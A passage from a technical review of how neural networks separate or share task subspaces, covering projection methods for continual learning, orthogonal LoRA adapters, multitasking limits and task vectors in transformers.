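The Gaussian assumption is the most important limitation, because it gives the whole network a single gain. Softplus and ReLU networks with clusters of specialised units don't fit this description, and several tasks might stay active in them at once. Marschall and colleagues, however, found a single winner in a ReLU network with added inhibition. One reviewer asked how the theory explains this, since the slope of a ReLU does not fall as its input rises.

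The model also gives every task its own dynamics, whereas trained networks reuse motifs across tasks. Two tasks that store a direction in the same ring would presumably not compete. The networks trained on twenty tasks had 256 units, a ratio of tasks to units (P/N) of only 0.08, so they may have had too few tasks per unit to produce the spontaneous state.

The theory mainly describes networks that have settled, but laboratory tasks involve inputs that keep changing. In the two-task example, the losing task's activity takes about 11 time constants to fall to 37 percent. That is about a second with the 100-millisecond time constant of the networks from Wang's group, so a short task might finish before the competition had much effect.

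Marschall and colleagues call the irregular fluctuations chaotic, but one reviewer noted that they did not measure whether tiny differences between two starting states grow over time, which is the usual test. The fluctuations near a selected cycle might be only temporarily unstable. The same reviewer thought "analytical theory" was too strong a term, because most of the equations need numerical solutions. The theory's predictions for the spontaneous state closely matched the simulations. Neither objection affects the competition between two tasks, which follows directly from the shared gain.

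## Learning tasks one after another without overwriting earlier ones

When a network trains on all its tasks together, gradient descent can repair the damage that one task's updates do to another. It can't do this when the tasks come one after another, because the old examples are no longer available. An update for a new input x shifts the output for an old input x′ in proportion to x·x′, so one remedy is to remove the part of every update that acts on old inputs.

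### Projecting the weight updates

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, call their version of this remedy orthogonal weight modification. It works as follows in each layer:

1. Train on the first task in the ordinary way.
2. Run the task's examples through the trained network and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix A.
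3. Compute the projector P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive constant. Multiplying a vector by P removes nearly all of the part that lies along old inputs.
4. Train on the next task, but multiply every update by P, which gives ΔW = η e xᵀP.
5. Add the new task's inputs to A, recompute P and continue.

In practice, Zeng and colleagues update P directly from the average input of each batch, so they don't have to store A.

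Suppose the old inputs lie along (1, 0) and the new input is (0.8, 0.6). If we ignore α, P turns the new input into (0, 0.6). The output for the old input (1, 0) changes by η e times (0, 0.6)·(1, 0), which is zero. Without the projection, it would have changed by 0.8 η e. The output for the new input changes by η e times (0, 0.6)·(0.8, 0.6), or 0.36 η e, compared with η e for an ordinary step. With η = 0.1, it takes about 19 steps to halve the error with the projection and about 7 without it. The network can still learn the new answer completely, but its weights must change about 1.7 times as much as they would without the projection.

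If the new input were (1, 0), P would turn it into zero and the network could not learn a different answer for it. This is a problem for context-dependent tasks, where the same stimulus requires different answers in different contexts. Zeng and colleagues added a layer that multiplies the stimulus features by signals derived from the context, so the same picture produces a different vector in each context. Their network then learned to sort the same faces by 40 attributes, one after another, with an average accuracy of about 90 percent. This was very close to the accuracy from training on all 40 together with a separate classifier for each.

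The network's classifier also learned 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters in sequence and recognised about 92 percent of the test images, compared with about 96 percent for people. But its visual features came from a network already trained on the same characters. With features trained on only 500 characters, accuracy on the other 3,255 was nearly 80 percent. When a whole network learned ten classes of natural images, two at a time, accuracy was 53 percent, compared with 40 percent for the next best method.

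### Recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, a small change in the weights can grow as activity feeds back. Duncker, Driscoll and colleagues (2020), in *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning*, therefore project each update on two sides. They combine the recurrent activity and the external input into one vector z, so the network computes Wz at each step. If G is the ordinary update, the new one is proportional to

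P_out G P_in

where P_in removes the directions that z occupied in earlier tasks and P_out removes the directions that Wz occupied.

In principle, P_in is enough, because an update that maps every old z to zero leaves every old Wz unchanged. In the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer asked why the second projection was needed, and another found it convincing but wanted a test of each projection alone. The second projection may help when the first is imperfect, such as when noise moves the activity outside the estimated subspace.

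The researchers trained networks on DelayPro, DelayAnti, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti in sequence. With ordinary gradient descent, performance on old tasks collapsed when training moved to a task with the opposite response rule. Two methods that penalise changes to important weights, including the one Wang's group had used, also failed to preserve all four tasks. With the two-sided projection, the networks could still perform all four, and later training rotated the fixed points of earlier tasks by less than 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

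The two Pro tasks still largely shared their stimulus subspaces, as did the two Anti tasks, while Pro and Anti tasks used nearly orthogonal ones. One reviewer could not see how tasks could share a subspace under this rule, and the researchers' response did not resolve the question. Tasks can probably share one because the projection restricts changes to the weights, not the activity itself, so a new task can use an old subspace as long as the existing weights do what it needs there. In the two-dimensional example, a new input along (1, 0) produces the old output without any learning.

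Networks trained on all four tasks at once did slightly better than sequentially trained ones and shared more structure between tasks. They stored the stimulus for Pro and Anti tasks in the same subspace during the memory period and used aligned rings for the response, whereas the sequentially trained networks had separate response rings. To reach a shared ring, activity from different starting points would have to converge in a subspace that an earlier task already uses, and the projection blocks the weight changes this requires. The ring that MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared in Driscoll and colleagues' later networks therefore probably depended on learning the tasks together.

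### Assigning subspaces in advance

Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces*, project the network's activity instead of its weight updates. Before training, they generate a random set of orthogonal directions for the network's second-to-last layer and divide them among the tasks. With 256 features and 20 tasks, each task gets 12 directions. The network projects its features onto the current task's directions before the readout, so it needs a task label even after training.

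This makes the gradients of different tasks orthogonal at that layer, but the weights between layers distort the angles between these gradients in earlier layers. The full method therefore also keeps the weight matrices close to rotations, which preserve angles, and replays a few stored examples of old tasks.

In a network with two hidden layers, the projection alone was enough to beat replay. On a series of digit tasks, each with its pixels scrambled differently, accuracy was 86.6 percent with the projection and 79.5 percent with replay. The results were different for a much deeper network that learned to classify photographs:

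| Method | Accuracy on the photographs |
|---|---|
| Projection alone | 50.3% |
| Replay alone | 59.6% |
| Projection and replay | 61.2% |
| Projection, replay and angle-preserving weights | 64.3% |
| Training on all tasks together | 71.0% |

Orthogonal features near the output therefore give a deep network little protection unless something also protects its earlier layers.

### Adding a pull towards the old weights

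Because of the constant α, the projector P does not fully block updates that affect old tasks. With α = 0.1 and a single old input (1, 0), P keeps about 9 percent of any update along that input. If training then removes an error of 1 on the new input (0.8, 0.6), the old output moves by 0.17, compared with 0.8 without projection. Long training can still overwrite the old task if the two tasks conflict, because the projection only slows movement in the protected directions.

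Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, address this by adding a pull towards the old weights:

θ ← θ + γ[Λ⁻¹g − (θ − μ)]

Here θ contains the network's weights, μ contains their values after the previous task, g is the gradient that improves the new task and γ is the step size. The matrix Λ measures how sharply performance on earlier tasks falls when the weights move in each direction. If Λ is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, the first term turns equal gradients of 1 into 0.01 and 1. It acts as a graded projection, and Kao and colleagues show that the methods of Zeng and Duncker approximate it. The second term stops the weights where the gain on the new task balances the estimated loss on the old ones.

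All three methods let recurrent networks of 256 units learn six laboratory tasks in sequence without catastrophic forgetting, but natural continual learning had the lowest average error. It also did best when a network of only 30 units had to learn 15 handwritten-digit tasks. Zeng's method was slightly better on image tasks where the network had to identify which task an image came from.

Kao and colleagues also tested a method that uses only a penalty on weight changes. With the penalty at its standard strength, the method failed badly on the six tasks, but at 100 to 1,000 times that strength it did about as well as the projection methods. The penalties in the experiment by Duncker and colleagues may therefore have failed partly because of their form or strength. A strong penalty combined with a common training algorithm also acts much like a projection, because it shrinks steps in much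 the same directions.

### Where projection breaks down

Each task leaves fewer free directions for later tasks. If earlier tasks occupy k of a layer's N directions, a training step on a new input in a random direction makes, on average, a fraction 1 − k/N of its normal progress. With 256 directions, that is half when 128 are in use and 6 percent when 240 are. Zeng and colleagues measured the remaining capacity by the rank of P, which is roughly the number of free directions. As they added characters or removed units, the rank fell, and accuracy stayed stable up to a point and then declined.

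Shan and colleagues encountered this limit when they used the two-sided projection on a different set of six tasks. Their network forgot less than it did with ordinary training, but each new task was harder to learn than the last, and the network did not become proficient at every task. Kao and colleagues had no such failure with their six tasks, so the limit must depend on the tasks and the network as well as the number of tasks.

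The old subspaces also have to be estimated. The network forgets if the estimate leaves out a direction that an old task needs, and wastes capacity if it includes directions that don't matter. To test for this, Kao and colleagues put Duncker's projection matrices into their own learning rule. This version did better than their usual one on the first task but generally worse on later ones, and the disadvantage grew with almost every task. This is what one would expect if the matrices protect too many directions.

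Projection also causes a problem when tasks are related, because the new task's inputs lie mostly in directions that earlier tasks already use. The network can reuse the old weights if they suit the new task, but the projection blocks a small correction that would help both tasks. When Shan and colleagues stopped training on each task early, the two-sided projection kept later training from improving performance on the earlier tasks.

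### Inferring the computation before performing it

Shan and colleagues avoid projection by dividing the work between two systems. The first infers which step of a task is under way, such as fixation, stimulus, memory or a particular kind of response. It builds its list of steps from the inputs and correct responses, one trial at a time, and adds a step when it encounters an unfamiliar one. The second system is a recurrent network with its own set of weights for every step:

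W(t) = Σ p_z(t) U_z V_zᵀ

Here p_z(t) is the probability that step z is under way at time t, and U_z V_zᵀ is the block of recurrent connections for that step. The input and output weights combine in the same way. A step with a probability near zero contributes almost nothing to the activity, so training barely changes its weights. Tasks that share a step use the same weights for it. The model does not constrain different steps to orthogonal subspaces.

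This system retained all six tasks, in several training orders, with about half as many trainable weights as the ordinary recurrent networks used for comparison. When training on each task stopped early, performance on old tasks kept improving as long as later tasks shared steps with them. The neuromodulated networks of Costacurta and colleagues, which have a similar design but learn their control signal by gradient descent, quickly forgot old tasks. Preventing forgetting therefore depended on inferring the steps, not only on dividing the weights into blocks.

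In another test, the model first learned MemoryPro and delay-free versions of the two memory tasks. The researchers then froze the recurrent network and let only the first system learn MemoryAnti. Accuracy reached about 83 percent within 40 trials, while three other methods that retrained the whole network reached 53 to 64 percent after 512.

The tasks suited the method because they consist of discrete steps that recur from one task to another. The system also receives a label for each task, and during training it uses the correct responses to infer the steps. It cannot distinguish steps with identical inputs and responses, so it merged the fixation and memory periods. Merging them did no harm here, but it could in tasks where the two periods require different computations.

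### Hebbian context gating and human learning

People may not need such protection. In a version of the tree-planting task, participants who learned one garden at a time did better on a later mixed test than those who alternated between the two. Ordinary networks do better when training alternates. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues reproduced the human pattern in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) by adding two mechanisms to a small ReLU network.

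The first is a context signal that carries over from trial to trial. If 80 percent of it carries over, the first trial of task B after a long block of task A has a signal of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. This hardly matters in long blocks, but when the tasks alternate at random, the signal is always a mixture. The network then tends to apply one compromise rule to both tasks, regardless of context.

The second mechanism protects the first task during blocked training. After each gradient step, the network applies Oja's rule, a form of Hebbian learning that keeps weights bounded. For a single unit, the rule finds the direction along which the inputs vary most. With two tasks, that direction is the difference between the two context signals, so the weights from the two contexts take opposite signs. This produces the same context gate that ordinary networks learn from mixed training. Units for task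 A are inactive during task B, so training on task B cannot overwrite their incoming weights. The effect resembles projecting task B's updates onto the axes of units that task A does not use.

With both mechanisms, the networks did better after blocked than after mixed training. After mixed training, they made more errors when the two gardens required different answers, as people did. The type of training also changed the rate of random errors in the networks, but not noticeably in people.

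The protection is also fragile, because the networks forgot more of the first task as the blocks became longer, and the two kinds of learning needed carefully balanced rates. With more than two tasks, the contexts no longer differ along a single direction, so it isn't clear that the same rule would assign each task its own units. The model shows one way a brain could learn the gate, but the behavioural data cannot establish that brains learn it this way.

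### Orthogonal adapters for language models

Developers often adapt a language model by freezing its weights and training a small addition called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The adapter adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. The rows of A are the few input directions the adapter reads, and the columns of B are the output directions it writes to. O-LoRA, a 2023 method, gives each new task its own adapter and penalises overlap between that adapter's input directions and those of earlier adapters.

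Liu, Fang and He (2026), in *CoDe-LoRA*, compared several methods on two series of language tasks, using average accuracy after the last task:

| Method | Standard series | Longer series |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, retrained on each task | 43.7% | 1.4% |
| New adapter for each task | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| New adapter with orthogonality penalty (O-LoRA) | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Separate adapters, with the input deciding which to use | 79.3% | 76.5% |
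| CoDe-LoRA | 80.4% | 79.1% |
| Training on all tasks together | 80.0% | 76.5% |

The penalty clearly helps, and *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Orthogonal-Subspace Adapter Tuning in LLMs Continual Learning* (2025) also found much less forgetting with orthogonal constraints, whatever the order of the tasks. But the largest improvement over O-LoRA came from keeping the adapters separate and using only one at a time. CoDe-LoRA does this too, but uses a shared adapter when an input doesn't clearly resemble any known task.

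Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty reduced the share of each update's squared size lying along input directions of earlier adapters from between 5.1 and 5.6 percent to about half a percent. It also lowered the average score on the next task, before any training on that task, from 49.5 to 43.7. The shared part of the updates was thus small but apparently useful, though this comparison used a single task order and random seed. In *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) found so much overlap between adapters for different tasks that reusing old ones reduced the number of active adapters by 20 to 70 percent without lowering performance.

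Orthogonal adapters also give a weaker guarantee than Zeng's projector, which is computed from the old inputs. Suppose an old adapter reads and writes only along (1, 0), and a new one reads and writes only along (0, 1). The adapters are orthogonal, but if the old task contains the input (1, 1), the new adapter responds to its second component and changes the output. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) uses this counterexample to withdraw an earlier proof that an orthogonality penalty limits forgetting. In image models, *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025) found that parameters important to earlier tasks still changed substantially under orthogonal adapter training.

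The penalty can also have little overlap to remove. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a language model with four billion parameters twenty invented facts, one after another. The O-LoRA penalty reduced the average overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029. The model correctly answered 46.7 percent of the questions that required using earlier facts, compared with 44.4 percent without the penalty, but this difference is too small to establish a benefit over three runs. The adapters have 16 dimensions and read inputs with 2,560, so the overlap expected by chance is 16/2,560, or about 0.006. The adapters were therefore almost as separate as random subspaces even without the penalty. This agrees with *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), which found that O-LoRA adds little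 when the tasks' gradients are already nearly orthogonal.

The training data mattered far more in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. After learning all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 46 percent of questions about earlier facts if it had learned each fact from varied examples, but only 1 percent if it had learned each from repeated statements. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact still typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. Later training had made these facts unusable without erasing them, and separating the adapters' input directions does not address that kind of loss.

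## What sharing between tasks gains and what it costs

Separating tasks protects them from interference, but it can also stop one task from helping another, as happened with orthogonal adapters and projected weight updates. A network that uses the same units or directions for several tasks tends to learn them faster and handle new ones better, but the tasks are more likely to interfere, especially when the network has to perform them at the same time.

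Almost all the networks described so far learned several tasks but performed them one at a time. Learning several tasks is called multi-task learning, and performing several at once is called multitasking. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) found a trade-off between the two in deep networks, as earlier work had found in shallow ones.

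### Nine tasks with three inputs and three outputs

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues at Princeton University used graphs to work out how many tasks a network can perform at once. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a stimulus has a colour, a shape and a texture, and the network can respond by speaking, pressing a key or pointing. Pairing each input with each output gives nine tasks. The network can't give two answers through one output, and the researchers also exclude pairs of tasks that use the same input, so at most three tasks can run at once.

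Suppose the three tasks that use the same input share one hidden representation of it. To name the colour and press a key for the shape at the same time, the network has to activate its representations of colour and shape and switch on speech and keys. But it has also learned to press keys for colours and to name shapes, so both outputs receive both signals. It can therefore run only one task at a time without crosstalk. If each of the nine tasks has its own hidden units instead, the units for naming colours connect only to speech. The network can then name the colour, press a key for the shape and point according to the texture at the same time.

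A separate direction for each of the nine mappings would help the first network. Making colour and shape orthogonal to each other would not, because training has made the keys respond to both, and the two representations may already be orthogonal. Separate directions would work as well as separate units in a linear network, but in a nonlinear one the tasks might still compete through a shared gain, as in the model of Marschall and colleagues.

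Most networks fall between these two extremes. To analyse them, one can draw each task as a point and connect two points if the tasks cannot run together. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other. The size of the largest group of points with no connections between them is the number of tasks the network can perform at once. A network that has learned only colour to speech, shape to keys and texture to pointing can run all three, even with one representation per input. If it also learns to press keys for colours, the number falls to two, because the new task makes colour to speech interfere with shape to keys even when the network isn't supposed to be performing the new task.

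In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) tested the method on 480 networks that had each learned between 4 and 30 tasks. They recorded the average activity for each task on its own and counted two tasks as sharing a representation if these averages correlated above 0.8. A graph built from these measurements predicted almost perfectly how many tasks a network could perform at the same time with more than 90 percent accuracy. Because the researchers had fixed some of the weights to make tasks with the same input share a representation, the experiment tests how sharing affects multitasking but gives little evidence about when training leads to sharing.

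A larger network still has a limit on how many tasks it can run at once. According to Petri and colleagues, this number grows in proportion to network size if the most compatible tasks are selected, but the expected number grows much more slowly if circumstances determine which tasks are needed. Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, proved that multitasking capacity trades off against the average number of connections per node in any architecture, although sparse, random-like networks do comparatively well. Both analyses treat interference as all or nothing, whereas real interference can be weak enough to ignore.

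People show a similar pattern. *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, by Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, discusses a 1975 experiment by Shaffer in which participants learned to repeat spoken words while typing a written text. They could not learn to type spoken words while reading a text aloud, even after extensive practice. Both conditions involve listening, reading, speaking and typing. But in the first, repeating can rely on the sounds of words and typing on their spelling, whereas each task in the second needs both sounds and spelling.

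### How sharing speeds up learning

If separate representations allow multitasking, why would a network share them? Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, answer with a simplified linear network in which gates, set by hand, select the input and output for each task. If M is the number of outputs, Q the number of tasks that can run at once and t the training time, then

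t² ∝ Q/M

With three outputs, a network that can run three tasks at once takes √3 (about 1.7) times as long to learn as one that shares everything.

The square root arises because the tasks share only the first of two layers. Let a be the strength of the weights from an input to its hidden representation, and b the strength of the weights from there to one output. Early in training, each grows in proportion to the other. If M tasks share the first layer, a receives M times as many useful updates, so da/dt = Mb while db/dt = a, and both grow exponentially at a rate of √M. If the outputs are divided into Q groups with separate hidden units, only M/Q tasks train each set of first-layer weights, so the rate falls to √(M/Q).

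Musslick and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks on nine tasks with three outputs. Each task depended on five input features, and tasks with different outputs shared anywhere from none to all five. The more features two tasks shared, the more similar their learned representations became and the worse the networks performed them together. In the later manuscript's repeat of the experiment, sharing features also made learning faster.

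That comparison changes the tasks along with the representations, so another experiment kept the tasks the same and varied how similar the weights from the context inputs were before training. This pushed some networks towards sharing and others towards separation. When related tasks used exactly the same features, networks pushed towards sharing learned faster but multitasked worse, and training time and multitasking accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 across the 40 starting conditions. The correlation was only 0.31 when tasks had 80 percent of their features in common and 0.26 when they had none, and neither was statistically significant. Sharing therefore sped up learning only when the tasks had a lot in common, but it harmed multitasking even when they didn't.

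Even the networks pushed hardest towards separation didn't multitask well when tasks used the same features. On average, the correct output received only about half of the activity among the five options. Practice at performing the tasks together separated them more effectively. In networks trained on single tasks, representations of tasks with the same input had an average correlation of 0.77. When 80 percent of the training examples required three tasks at once and the stimuli required conflicting responses, the correlation fell to 0.34. With compatible stimuli, it stayed at 0.66 or above, presumably because crosstalk does little harm when both signals lead to the same response. Practice at multitasking also made the networks learn the single tasks more slowly.

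### Abstract representations and transfer to new tasks

Sharing can also help with tasks or conditions that are new to the network. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, call a representation abstract if it supports this kind of generalisation. They trained feedforward networks to classify stimuli in many different ways, using inputs that mixed several continuous variables nonlinearly, as early sensory areas do. The networks developed abstract representations of the variables, whether they learned from correct answers or from rewards, and then learned new tasks from few examples. This held even when some tasks depended on context.

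A simple case suggests why the number of tasks matters. Suppose each stimulus has a size and a brightness, and each task is to decide whether some weighted sum of the two is positive. A network trained on one task needs to keep only that sum. With twenty tasks, it needs twenty sums, but all depend on the same two numbers. The network can compute them efficiently by representing size and brightness along two directions and letting each output combine them. A twenty-first task of the same kind then needs only a new readout.

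Researchers test for abstraction across conditions as they do across tasks, by training a decoder in one and testing it in another. Suppose the activity is (x, 0, 1) in context A and (x, 0, −1) in context B. A decoder for x trained in A works equally well in B because x moves the activity in the same direction in both, and the third number still identifies the context. If the activity in B were (0, x, −1), the code for x would be orthogonal to the one in A, and the decoder's output in B would not depend on x. The first arrangement allows transfer, but a readout that responds to x in A will also respond to it in B, which is a problem if B requires the opposite response.

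Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, measured this with a parallelism score. They measured how activity changed when one rule replaced another, repeated the measurement with the other rules held at different values, and averaged the cosines between these changes. A score of 1 means the switch always shifts activity in the same direction.

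The tasks combined one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules, giving 64 combinations. Participants practised four combinations that together covered all twelve rules. They could then recombine these rules with a small loss of accuracy, scoring 84.2 percent on new combinations and 87.7 percent on the practised ones, where guessing would give 25 percent. New combinations that shared two rules with a practised one were slightly easier than those that shared only one, at 84.9 and 83.5 percent.

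In brain scans of the participants, the average parallelism score in regions where it was statistically significant was 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. The codes were somewhat parallel but far from perfectly so, though noise in the scans would also lower the scores.

Practice on single rules raised the artificial networks' accuracy on the 64 combinations to only 31.5 percent. Learning pairs of rules produced more parallel representations. When the researchers trained networks on both single rules and pairs, parallelism and accuracy on the full tasks were highly correlated during training. This fits the idea that parallel representations support generalisation, though parallelism and accuracy could also both increase simply because the network is learning the rules.

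### Transfer and interference in people and networks

The drawbacks of sharing described so far come from running tasks at the same time. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, studied the drawbacks when tasks are learned one after another. Their 305 participants learned where six fictional plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. In task A, every plant's winter position was at a fixed angle from its summer position, for example 120 degrees clockwise. Task B had six new plants, and its angle was the same as in task A (the Same group), 30 degrees different (Near) or 180 degrees different (Far). Participants then returned to the plants of task A without feedback on the winter positions. Nobody told them that the task had changed.

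The researchers also trained a linear network with one hidden layer on each participant's sequence of trials. In the Near group, the networks applied much of what they had learned on task A to task B. When they returned to task A, they used the rule from task B, having completely overwritten the old one. In the Far group, the networks learned task B slowly, almost from scratch, but kept the rule from task A. The subspaces for the two tasks coincided in the Same and Near groups and were orthogonal in the Far group. ReLU networks had the same pattern of transfer and interference.

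In the Near group, learning task B changed the answers for task A because both tasks used the same weights from the hidden layer to the outputs and their hidden activity lay in the same subspace. The weights from the inputs to the hidden layer could not conflict, since the tasks involved different plants and each plant had its own input unit.

The right angle in the Far group follows from the geometry of the required answers. Suppose a plant's summer position is (1, 0) and the rule for task A places its winter position at (0, 1). The full answer is then (1, 0, 0, 1). A rule that differs by 180 degrees gives (1, 0, 0, −1), and the dot product of these answers is 1 − 1 = 0. In general, the angle between the two sets of answers is half the difference between the rules, which is 15 degrees for Near and 90 degrees for Far. The tasks in the Far group are therefore orthogonal for the network, even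 though their rules are opposite. Tasks whose required answers conflict directly could behave differently.

People showed the same trends, but more weakly. At the switch to task B, accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points more in the Far group than in the Near group. When participants returned to task A, the estimated probability of using the wrong rule was about 0.2 higher in the Near group. More transfer does not always mean more interference, though. The Same group transferred the most, but its old and new rules couldn't conflict. Similarly, Menghi and colleagues' networks learned faster when two tasks had identical dimensions and a similar structure, but the tasks interfered when their dimensions were only similar.

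The Near group also split into two kinds of participant. When they returned to task A, about 47 percent, whom Holton and colleagues call lumpers, used the rule from task B. The others, called splitters, went back to the rule from task A. The researchers compared both kinds with rich and lazy networks.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when task B began | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
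| Accuracy on a plant whose winter position they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer positions, which have to be memorised | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Share of plants correctly assigned to the first or second half of the study | 75.5% | 90.2% | not tested | not tested |

Lumpers were better at anything they could work out from the rule, but splitters were better at remembering individual plants, so the difference was not just that splitters paid less attention. The lazy networks matched splitters better than networks with replay, protected weights or separate modules did, because splitters also generalised poorly within a single task.

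The two tasks' subspaces were about 75 degrees apart in the lazy networks and half a degree apart in the rich ones. Random directions would also give a large angle, and lazy networks keep much of their random starting code. Their subspaces are probably separate because the networks never learned the structure the tasks share, whereas training produced the separation in the Far group.

Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity, so their comparison of people with rich and lazy networks is based on behaviour alone. We also don't know whether the same people would be lumpers in a different task, or if this one lasted longer than 35 minutes. The study tested only three degrees of similarity, so it is unclear where between 30 and 180 degrees a network stops reusing its old subspace.

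### Where two pathways should branch

A network can also share some layers and separate others. In *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior*, Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) trained deep networks to recognise words and musical genres, and varied the layer at which the speech and music pathways split. The best network shared its early layers and then split. Early processing of sound is apparently useful for both tasks, while later features are more specific. The network also predicted responses in the human auditory cortex better than a standard model based on sound filters.

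Kell and colleagues chose the possible branching points themselves. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, instead trained a network on faces and objects without giving it separate pathways. The network learned to separate the tasks, and silencing the filters that mattered most for faces mainly harmed face recognition. Networks trained only on objects recognised faces poorly, and vice versa, so the two tasks seem to need partly different features. Other categories, such as food and cars, separated to varying degrees.

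Some later results are consistent with this. For example, the arithmetic networks of Shi and colleagues have shared early weights and specialised late ones. The 2025 study measured where activity lies rather than which filters each task needs, so its finding that faces, whole people and objects occupy almost the same subspace does not necessarily contradict Dobs and colleagues.

Brains can separate even closely related tasks. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* describes macaques that sorted the same animal images by two independent schemes. In their prefrontal cortex, 29 percent of neurons were active during only one scheme and 2 percent during both.

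### What decides the best balance

How much sharing helps learning depends mostly on how similar the tasks are. It helps when tasks need the same features and compatible answers. If the answers differ slightly, sharing still speeds up learning, but the old task needs protection or occasional practice. If the tasks have nothing in common, sharing helps little. How the network separates tasks also matters, since modular networks can learn a new context quickly when its rules match those of an old one.

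A network needs spare capacity to separate its tasks fully. With three inputs and three outputs, it needs nine hidden representations, compared with three if tasks share them. With ten of each, it needs 100 instead of ten. But extra units alone do not make a network separate its tasks. Driscoll and colleagues found that networks nearly ten times larger still shared their motifs. Musslick and colleagues doubt that a shortage of neurons explains why people are so bad at multitasking, because the brain is so large. They think a better explanation is that sharing representations makes learning faster.

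Whether separation is worth the slower learning depends on how often tasks must run at the same time and how long the network will use them. Sagiv and colleagues model this as a choice between a shared strategy that learns fast and a separate one that learns slowly. Every correct answer earns 1 point. With the shared strategy, the tasks in a trial must run in sequence, so the second loses C points, the third 2C and so on.

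In the simulated environment, 70 percent of trials contain one task, and trials with two, three and four tasks make up 10 percent each. Once learning is complete, the separate strategy earns an average of 1.6 points per trial and the shared one earns C less. If the shared strategy takes about 200 trials to learn and the separate one 400, then over 1,000 trials the shared strategy earns about 800 × (1.6 − C) points and the separate one 600 × 1.6 = 960, so sharing is better if C is below 0.4. Over 10,000 trials, sharing is better only if C is below about 0.03.

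An agent that values early rewards more than late ones favours sharing even when separation would eventually yield more reward, and the simulated agents showed this preference over a wide range of settings. Sagiv and colleagues assumed the learning curves rather than deriving them from a trained network, so the thresholds are only illustrative.

The model offers a reason why people at first perform new tasks one at a time and can combine some of them after long practice. Musslick and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Garner and Dux in which the neural representations of two tasks became more distinct after participants practised the tasks both separately and together. The study therefore doesn't show which kind of practice separated the representations.

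## Task subspaces in transformers and in merged models

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of activity for each. Every layer updates these vectors by bringing in information from other tokens (attention) and by passing each vector through a small feed-forward network.

A language model usually has no context input that names the task, so it has to infer the task from the text. Tasks can be separate in the model's activity, while its weights stay fixed, or in the changes that training on each task makes to the weights. Evidence about one kind of separation is not enough to show whether the other exists. Researchers use the term "task vector" in both cases. An activity task vector represents a task in population activity, as in the recurrent networks of Wang's group, while a weight task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned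 model's weights and those of the model it started from.

### Recognising a familiar task and working out a new one

In one experiment, Yan and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the rolls of a biased die. A transformer could either work out which familiar die the rolls probably came from and predict accordingly, or estimate the die's probabilities from the rolls so far, which also works for a die it has never seen.

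For familiar dice, Yan and colleagues define the activity task vector θ of a die as the average activity late in its sequences, minus the average over all dice. Suppose there are three equally common dice, and the chance of a six is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the others. After two sixes, the probabilities of the three dice are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The task-related part of the activity is then roughly

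0.67θ₁ + 0.17θ₂ + 0.17θ₃

With more rolls, the activity moves towards the vector of the correct die. When the researchers replaced this part of the activity with a mixture they chose, the model's predictions moved towards those the mixture implied, and the mismatch between them fell from 0.11 to 0.03. This is causal evidence that the model uses the mixture.

A new die doesn't fit this scheme. The three task vectors add up to zero, so they span only a plane, while a six-sided die has five free probabilities. Yan and colleagues proved that if similar activity leads to similar predictions, a model that predicts well for many new sources must have activity outside the subspace it uses for familiar ones. The proof does not establish the angle at which the activity leaves that subspace.

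In the trained models, that angle depended on the number of rare sources in the training data. Three frequent sources supplied 90 percent of the sequences, and the rare sources shared the rest. When there were few rare sources, activity for new sources stayed largely within the familiar subspace. The shift to near-orthogonality described earlier occurred only when there were many rare sources.

Adding more rare sources also left fewer examples of each, so the number of sources may not itself cause the switch to the general method. When the researchers kept the number of examples per rare source constant, the switch disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network up to 16 times wider only delayed the switch. The model therefore seems to adopt the general method when each rare source appears too seldom to be memorised, not because the network runs out of space.

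Lesions show that the two subspaces have different functions. The table shows what share of the benefit from earlier tokens each lesion removed. The other two experiments used sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, and pairs of numbers related by a linear rule.

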